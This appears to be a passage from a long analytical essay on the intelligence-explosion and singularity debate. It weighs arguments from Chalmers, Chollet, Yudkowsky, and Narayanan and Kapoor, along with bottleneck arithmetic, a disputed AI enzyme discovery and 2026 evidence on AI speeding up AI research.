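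Search engines and language models have since learned from billions of people in a broadly similar way. But a company can store a trained model in one building, so intelligence that grew across a network doesn't have to stay spread across it. Heylighen could answer that the stored model soon goes out of date unless the network keeps supplying new information. That is true, but cameras, robots and other programs could supply it too. His argument is a good reason to keep a machine connected to the world, but a much weaker reason to think the network must always include people.

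A network of people without much better machines would also improve slowly. The economist Robin Hanson, another contributor, pointed out that average IQ scores were already rising by three points a decade. Chalmers calculated that this would add only 90 points in 300 years. He thought economic and cultural development might add more, but saw little reason to expect a gain within centuries as large as the gap between a mouse and a human.

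### What a body and a culture would cost

Chalmers told Heylighen that engineers could simulate a body and companions for an AI instead of giving it a robot body and real companions. He said that an AI in rich surroundings would also have whatever it needed to acquire values, but admitted that simulating the surroundings might take more resources than simulating a brain alone.

The extra computing may be modest, because a simulation has to supply only what reaches the senses, as a video game does. In 2006 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated that a human eye sends the brain roughly ten million bits a second, less than a good video connection carries. Simulated companions would need more computing, since each needs its own mind, and a village of 150 would need about 150 times as much as one mind. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every eighteen months, in about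 eleven years the village will cost what one mind costs today.

Simulations can also save time. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI taught a robot hand to turn a block by giving it about a hundred years of simulated practice in 50 hours. They varied the friction and weights at random, so that the real hand would be like one more variation. But this worked because engineers already understood blocks and friction well enough to simulate them. If a simulated scientist looks at a cell that no real scientist has studied, the program has to make up what the microscope shows, so discovering something new about real cells still means waiting for experiments on them.

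How much this waiting matters depends on its length. In the argument about speed alone, the first doubling takes two years and each later one half as long as the last. Suppose every doubling also requires some time in the world that faster thinking can't shorten:

| Time in the world for each doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 4 years |
| Three weeks, like a quick laboratory test | 4.6 years |
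| One year | 14 years |
| Twenty years, like a human upbringing | 204 years |

Any fixed delay prevents growth from becoming infinitely fast, but with a delay of three weeks, growth would still be faster than anything in economic history. Heylighen's argument rules out an explosion only if the delay lasts for years. Human childhood is poor evidence that the delay must be that long, because every child has to learn from scratch, while engineers can copy what one machine has learned into a million others. Collins's point about growing up in a society doesn't change this, since one upbringing might be enough for a machine and all its copies.

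Some current delays are short but hard to remove. Anthropic says in *Claude accelerates protein design* that language models help people design proteins that stick to a chosen target, which used to take months per target. Testing the designs in a laboratory still takes weeks.

Preparing an AI's surroundings takes work too. Anthropic compares an AI agent in biology to a powerful car in an Italian hill town, where the narrow streets limit the car more than its engine does. Someone searching genetic databases can easily mistake a partial genome for a complete one, so the company wants databases that agents can use reliably. Anthropic also describes how Claude approached rare diseases quite differently from a clinician. Researchers interviewed an expert, wrote down each step of the diagnosis and taught Claude the method, and Claude then did well. Both tasks need skilled people, though they may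 have to do each one only once.

Chalmers expected good simulations of individual brain cells and their connections by 2100, then allowed another century for the rest of the brain and "another century for embodiment and environmental interactions". That would put human-level AI around 2300, which still fits his premise that people will build it within centuries, but not Kurzweil's prediction that it will arrive by 2029.

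### Chollet's case against an explosion

In November 2017 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". He expected civilisation to create AI more intelligent than any one person. But he thought this AI, working alone, would be no more able than a person to build something more intelligent than itself.

Chollet argued that a brain is only one part of what makes someone intelligent. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company, he wrote, never acquire language. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Most of what people can do today depends on books, tools and institutions that nobody could have built alone. Chollet added that people with exceptionally high IQs don't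 take over the world, so a better brain alone brings little power.

Chollet also denied that self-improvement leads to explosive growth. Better robots help factories make better robots, and larger empires can raise larger armies. In each case, he argued, some other part of the system becomes a bottleneck. Science has more researchers and better instruments than ever, yet he judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years.

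### Yudkowsky's answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied the following month in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He quoted the essay passage by passage and answered each point. He said he was testing Chollet's arguments, not trying to prove that an explosion would happen.

Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky responded by comparing ways to predict coin flips. One forecaster always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent, which is ideal for one particular coin and bad for most others. Another uses Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, or about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. This second forecaster can learn the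 bias of any coin but misses a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. A person notices the pattern and is therefore a more general learner.

The no free lunch theorem gives equal weight to all possible worlds, including those where a thousand heads in a row are no evidence about the next toss. We don't live in such a world, so one learner can be better than another across nearly all the problems that matter. This fully answers Chollet's use of the theorem, but not his point that learners need experience.

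Yudkowsky agreed that minds need some experience, but saw no reason to think they need a lot. He asked what would follow if an AI took three days to master an octopus's body. He made a similar argument about children raised without company. The part of the brain that handles vision needs light in infancy because our ancestors always had light, but this doesn't show how much of our ability to see comes from the light.

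Yudkowsky pointed out that all human brains, even those of exceptional people, share nearly the same design. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. Nobody could have predicted from the limits of the cleverest chimpanzee that people could reach the Moon, so we can infer little about machines from the limits of the cleverest person.

Yudkowsky also doubted that large groups pool their intelligence well. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people in a single game of chess, even though they discussed their moves online and had four strong young players to advise them. In 2017 a program called AlphaGo Zero, starting with only the rules of Go, took three days of play against itself to overtake everything people had learned about the game. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between Go and the problems that civilisation solves, and asked anyone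 who did to say where it was.

Problems might be divided by how quickly a machine gets feedback on its mistakes. A Go program gets the result of a game immediately and can play millions of them, whereas a drug designer may wait years for the result of one trial. Success at Go is therefore weak evidence about medicine, though the boundary isn't sharp, because better simulations can shorten the wait for feedback.

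Yudkowsky allowed for such delays. He imagined AI researchers thinking a thousand times faster, with computers but no new physical experiments, and guessed that progress might be only fifty times faster. That implies that a little under 2 per cent of the work can't be sped up. If the share were 20 per cent, progress would be only about five times faster. Chollet gave no figure for the bottlenecks he described, and Yudkowsky's was a guess, so neither showed how large an explosion the bottlenecks would allow.

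### Straight lines and curves

Chollet said that civilisation's progress was roughly linear, and Yudkowsky replied that a graph of world GDP refutes this. They may have been measuring different things. If inventors make one improvement a year and each adds 3 per cent to output, the number of improvements rises linearly while output doubles about every 23 years. Yudkowsky broadly accepted that science had recently advanced at a steady pace, but he blamed this on human bureaucracies and didn't expect a single machine to have that problem.

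In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published evidence that supports Chollet's point about bottlenecks. They found that keeping Moore's Law on course took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each advance had become harder, and adding researchers made up the difference. But an explosion remains possible for the same reason, because a company that has one capable AI researcher can add thousands more by running copies of it.

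Chollet also wrote that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920. That stopped being true in 2026, when AI systems solved dozens of well-known open problems in a few months. His bottlenecks should matter least in mathematics, since a computer can check a proof without waiting for anything to happen in the world.

Chollet has become more optimistic about machines. In 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, which is the idea behind his ARC puzzles. In 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to build AI that learns as efficiently as people do and speeds up science. The same year, he shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five, whereas in 2017 he had written that civilisation would develop superhuman AI "over centuries". The shorter forecast doesn't contradict his claim about bottlenecks, because AGI could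 arrive soon and still improve gradually.

### Who discovered the enzyme?

A dispute in biology shows how hard it is to say where a discovery took place. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, as a strange pattern of repeats in the DNA of bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists", had found a similar pattern beside an enzyme. The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA, and it comes from viruses that infect bacteria.

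About 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 genetic sequences in 21 hours, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that they identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20. One agent then spotted the repeats "by eye", according to Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026).

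Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that the team had nicknamed them "jumbotrons", after the "jumbo" viruses where Mestre first encountered them, and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team hadn't published its findings, but it had shared some of them with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Anthropic replied that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't read them.

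Mestre wanted to know whether the AI had reached the result by its own reasoning or with some guidance from his team's work, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026). He was concerned that Anthropic might have used the team's information to train later models. It is also unclear how much people guided the search. Anthropic's technical report describes a search without human intervention, followed by a second phase in which the company's scientists directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had "mostly, though not entirely" found the system.

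Anthropic could test for a leak by training a model only on text from before Mestre's team began using Claude, then giving it the same databases and instructions. If that model also picked out the repeats, the discovery could be explained without the team's conversations. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a model with less training text might be less capable. The test also wouldn't show how much the instructions helped. For example, telling the model to look near reverse transcriptases would give it a specialist's judgement about where new systems are likely to be.

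Even if there was no leak, the agents relied on sequences that other biologists had collected and on the knowledge, from CRISPR's history, that such repeats are worth investigating. Mestre's team relied on both, and also on Claude. Dependence on a scientific community is therefore no reason to deny that a machine discovered something, unless we deny it of people too. But it does count against the idea that a machine makes discoveries by itself. Heylighen could call the databases, the agents and the biologists parts of one Global Brain. Yudkowsky could reply that it matters little whether 950 agents count as many machines or one, as long as they act coherently.

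By early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does for the virus, and Anthropic's scientists had not shown that the enzyme is active. The search had taken less than a day, but people still did all the laboratory work. Amodei has said that Claude may one day run the equipment. People would then no longer have to do that task, but the experiments would still have to wait for bacteria to grow.

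## What would these arguments change in forecasts of a singularity?

If experiments have to wait for bacteria to grow, a singularity would take longer but could still happen. A sound argument that no machine can do biology would matter far more, while an argument that machines do biology without understanding it wouldn't change the date.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) calls Penrose's and Searle's arguments against thinking machines "widely respected" and says that a singularity might never come if either is valid. In that case, Vinge expected the first sign in the early 2000s, when computer hardware would stop improving because engineers couldn't automate the increasingly complicated work of designing it. People would have very powerful machines, but none of them would "wake up". The period would seem like a golden age, even though progress would end.

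Hardware didn't level off in that way. Processors' clock speeds stopped rising around 2005 because of heat, but chipmakers kept adding computing power by putting more processors on each chip. Software now does much of the detailed work of chip layout. This is weak evidence against Penrose and no evidence against Searle, who accepted that a machine might design chips as well as any engineer and still understand nothing. If Searle was right and Penrose was wrong, Vinge had no reason to expect his warning sign.

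### Which arguments would stop it

A sound claim about ability would rule out Chalmers's first premise, that people will build a machine as intelligent as an average human. A claim about understanding does not affect any of his three premises, because they concern only what machines do. Claims about location affect estimates of how long each step takes and how many people, machines and laboratories it needs.

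| Argument | Kind of claim | Effect on a singularity, if sound |
|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith: nobody can model a system as complex as a brain | Ability | Prevents one that depends on computers |
| Penrose: mathematical insight needs physics that no computer can reproduce | Ability | Delays it until engineers can use that physics |
| Dreyfus: nobody can state everyday know-how as rules | Ability | Rules out AI made of hand-written rules, but perhaps not AI that learns |
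| Lucas: each machine has a true sentence it can't prove | Ability | None, since the sentence has no practical use |
| Jaeger: only living things have goals of their own | Ability | Slows it if people must keep deciding what to work on |
| Searle: running a program isn't enough for understanding | Understanding | None on the date, but a large one on what the result is worth |
| Winograd and Flores: a machine can't make a commitment | Location, since the commitment rests with people | Slows the use of machines where somebody has to be answerable |
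| Hayek: useful knowledge is scattered and keeps changing | Location | Produces many competing machines instead of one |
| Heylighen and Chollet: intelligence grows through a body, a culture and tools | Location | Slows it down or spreads it across a network |

Even if machines lack some human ability, an intelligence explosion might still happen. Good's argument requires only a machine that designs machines well, and a machine that can't calm a frightened child may be excellent at that. An opponent therefore has to find a missing ability that AI research depends on. A scientist's judgement about which experiments are worth running, which AI researchers call "research taste", is a better candidate than humour. It resembles what Dreyfus called zeroing in, and most scientists who have it can't explain it.

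A limit on computers also leaves open other routes to superhuman intelligence. Vinge listed three besides a computer that thinks by itself: a network of computers and their users, a very close link between a person and a machine, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought it should be easier to build on human minds than to work out what they are and then construct one. Heylighen's Global Brain is close to Vinge's network, so someone who agrees with Heylighen about where intelligence comes from can still expect a singularity.

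### What an upload would be worth

Claims about understanding matter most to people who hope to upload their minds to a computer. An upload would remember the original person's childhood and greet the family by name, whether or not it felt anything. If Searle is right and the computer only runs a program, the person has died and the relatives are talking to a machine with no experiences. They couldn't find out by talking to it, because a good enough copy would talk the same way in either case.

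The patient would therefore have to decide on philosophical grounds, and how much they risk depends on how long they would otherwise live. Someone with a week to live loses little by trying, while a healthy thirty-year-old might give up fifty years of life and leave only a recording.

The same doubt applies to a whole civilisation of machines. In 2014 Nick Bostrom imagined a society full of technical marvels with nobody there to enjoy them, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Economists would measure the same growth in that society as in one full of happy minds. Wrongly assuming that machines have no minds would also be terrible, because if Searle is wrong, people might create billions of beings that can suffer and treat them as equipment.

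### The part that AI can't speed up

Claims about location are mostly about delay, so we can put numbers on them. Suppose a project takes 100 days, including 20 days of waiting that nobody can shorten. If AI does the other 80 days of work a hundred times faster, that work takes 0.8 days. The whole project then takes 20.8 days, about 4.8 times faster than before.

If AI can't speed up a share f of the work and does the rest s times faster, the whole project runs 1/(f + (1 − f)/s) times faster. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl used this reasoning in 1967 to argue that adding processors to a computer would help less than people hoped.

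| Share that AI can't speed up | Rest runs 2 times faster | Rest runs 10 times faster | Rest runs 100 times faster | Limit for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

While AI only doubles the speed of the rest of the work, the three projects speed up by similar amounts. A laboratory whose work has become 1.7 times faster can't tell from that figure whether it will eventually work at five times its old speed or fifty.

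The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they often don't. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they used to. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, points out that if every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, faster coding can raise output only to a limit. If the other work took half of the engineers' time, output could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that they now write code nobody would have bothered with before, so progress may have risen by much less than the amount of code. One commenter on Kwa's post described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

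### Experiments, trust, law and adoption

Medicine shows how large the fixed share can be. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. A program that produced the design in two seconds would have saved two days. Most of the eleven months went on manufacturing the vaccine, giving it to volunteers, and waiting until enough people in the trial had caught the disease.

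But eleven months was remarkably short, because testing a vaccine usually takes years. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and regulators let stages of testing overlap. So people can shrink the share that AI can't speed up, though here they did it with money and regulatory permission. AI could also help by predicting which vaccines will fail, so that nobody wastes a trial on them.

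Trust often depends on a track record. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, but 5,000 cars would need three months. The length of the test therefore depends on how many cars the authorities allow on the road, not on how intelligent the cars are.

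Lawmaking is harder to speed up by adding machines. AI can draft a bill overnight, but legislators still have to agree on it, and they may have good reasons to take their time. A new law can also increase the share of work that machines can't speed up. If every prescription needs a doctor's signature, patients can get prescriptions only as fast as doctors sign them, even if a program diagnoses patients instantly.

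Factories were slow to adopt even a technology as useful as electricity. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work, and this took about forty years. AI might shorten such delays by planning the new layout itself. A new company can also start with the right layout and take customers from an old one that is slow to change.

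AI research avoids most of these delays. A company that invents a better coding program can use it the same afternoon, without patients, customers or a regulator's approval, and can go back to the old one if it fails. The main remaining delay is the wait for computers. If a company can afford a hundred large experiments a month, a million artificial researchers can't run more than a hundred, though they might choose better ones. Building more chip factories and power stations takes years. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that a shortage of data could also slow progress, and Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that such frictions make self-improvement real but gradual. But the fixed share is probably much smaller for AI research than for medicine, so AI could become far more capable within a few years while hospitals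 changed slowly.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known case for slow change, "AI as Normal Technology", in April 2025. Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they were grouping AI with electricity, the car and the internet, not calling it boring.

They divide a technology's progress into four stages, each with its own speed limits. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate them with programming:

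1. Researchers develop a method, such as a language model.
2. A company turns it into a product, such as an editor that writes code.
3. Early users try it, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves.
4. People and organisations change how they work, so that everyone might have software made to fit them.

Products have to become safe and reliable, users have to learn, and organisations, laws and customs have to change. Narayanan expects the large effects to take decades.

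In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that faster progress in the first stage would make little difference, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI and it can't remove them by improving its own design. They don't expect capabilities to stop growing, and they told readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 that the disappointment was no reason to accept their view.

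They write that human intelligence is special because people have mastered tools, including AI, and that biology does not set its limit. They therefore expect better AI to make people more capable too. This leads them to a testable prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but the model has diffused only when people use it for things that matter. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on a given day. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to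 12 per cent in 2024. These figures are from the early years of chatbots, so they are weak evidence of how quickly people will take up the much better systems of 2026.

Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. He replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think the best human teams are near the limit of accuracy. They answered that their claim was about people who use polls, statistics and computers, not unaided human brains. They think such teams already get nearly everything out of the available information. That is a reasonable guess, but they haven't shown it, and a contest between the best programs and the best teams would test it.

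*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the word "normal". It cites an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee AI that company bosses could consult on most of their big decisions. No earlier technology could give such advice. The more serious problem is with using past technologies to predict how long adoption takes. Electricity couldn't redesign a factory or teach anyone to use it. If AI can do the work of adoption, including training staff and rewriting old software, the history of electricity is a poor guide.

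The four stages also describe helpful uses of AI better than harmful ones. A hospital needs approval before it lets AI treat patients, but a thief can use AI to break into the hospital's computers without approval. Social limits could therefore slow the benefits of AI more than the dangers.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, isn't central to the view. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the guide that researchers were nowhere near achieving it. They added in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if anyone achieved recursive self-improvement.

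### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, where METR's staff worked for eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that the models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 until then, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4.

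METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration and called this judgement very uncertain. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where Jaeger would expect machines to do best. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

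The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took the findings as a serious warning. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he stressed that METR had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But when a project is running at twice its old speed, one that can speed up at most fivefold looks almost the same as one that can speed up a hundredfold, so the fact that METR observed no bottleneck is weak evidence that none exists.

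By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. AI was taking over parts of the work, but people were still involved.

Then in late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement may be compatible with Google's October report. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which can be valuable before it changes the overall pace. The pace may also have changed after Google collected the figures for the report. An interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, so the October finding should count for more until Google publishes a new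 measurement.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly in the public models METR tests, and that it is getting harder to measure by how much.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts five days after METR's assessment appeared. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Attributing four fifths of METR's extra 0.9 to AI gives roughly the same figure. Making each researcher 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress by less, because progress also depends on computing power, which more productive researchers don't increase.

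All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. By their definition, a company has one when it would rather keep its AI and dismiss all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Chalmers would call such a slowdown a defeater. The group wants a pause, partly because it thinks companies are not on course to make such a system safe.

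The group used several methods to forecast when AI will become a superhuman researcher. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste along a straight line gives a date between July and the end of 2027. Extrapolating from employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, though employees may exaggerate. The group's main model, restricted to the cases that fit METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

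That last date deserves the most caution. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. They admit that they don't yet know why the model was wrong, and keeping only the cases that match the new figure doesn't fix whatever caused the mistake. Their earlier forecasts had erred in the opposite direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent.

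The straight line for research taste is also where the old arguments matter most. If Dreyfus was right that this kind of judgement can't come from anything without human needs and a human body, the line should flatten before machines match the best researchers. The group's model put AI's taste in September 2026 at about the level of a typical human researcher. That estimate is a model output rather than a test result, so it doesn't refute Dreyfus. A good test of research taste would be better evidence on this question than another coding benchmark.

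### Has it already begun?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity". He added that it was part of one long exponential curve with no single tipping point. In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. Both men lead companies that benefit when people believe AI is about to change everything, though people who worry about AI also take such statements seriously.

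Whether they are right depends on which singularity they mean. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines to take over the design of machines, which hasn't happened, and Clark's own forecast puts it in the future. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (May 2026) wrote that society was entering a period in which AI research would be automated end to end. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* quotes Clark's estimate of at least a 60 per cent chance that an AI could build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. Altman's description fits Kurzweil's version better, since Kurzweil emphasised acceleration. Vinge's version, in which people can no longer foresee what comes next, is harder to judge, though three months of progress had just badly surprised a group of professional forecasters.

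Economic growth so far offers little support for the claim. If an intelligence explosion had reached the whole economy, output might be growing by 25 per cent a year, doubling about every three years. No large economy is growing nearly that fast.

But ordinary growth doesn't rule out a coming explosion, because improvement could happen inside AI companies first. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect ordinary growth, and so would the AI Futures Project in the year before its predicted superhuman researcher arrives.

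### What would tell the two views apart

The most useful evidence would come from comparing what happens inside AI companies with what happens outside them. More users or higher test scores wouldn't help much to settle the disagreement, because both sides expect them.

Suppose that by 2029 AI does nearly all AI research and models improve five times as fast as they did in 2024, while productivity in the wider economy grows by 2 per cent a year and new drugs take as long as ever to reach patients. That would be strong evidence for social limits, especially if companies had to keep people in charge because customers, insurers and courts required it. If progress at the AI companies instead got stuck at two or three times the 2024 pace, even though AI wrote all the code and chose most of the experiments, the bottleneck would lie in research itself, as Chollet argued.

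Other results would count against the social-limits view. New firms run almost entirely by AI might take most of established firms' customers within two or three years, which no firm built on electric motors did. Productivity might grow by more than 5 per cent a year for several years in ordinary industries such as construction and health care. Regulators might accept simulated patients in place of most human trials because the simulations kept proving accurate. This last result would be especially strong evidence, because AI would have shortened a step that Narayanan and Kapoor consider external to it.

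Some of these signs would take years to appear in official statistics. Drug approvals and company failures are public within weeks, so they may be earlier signs than GDP.
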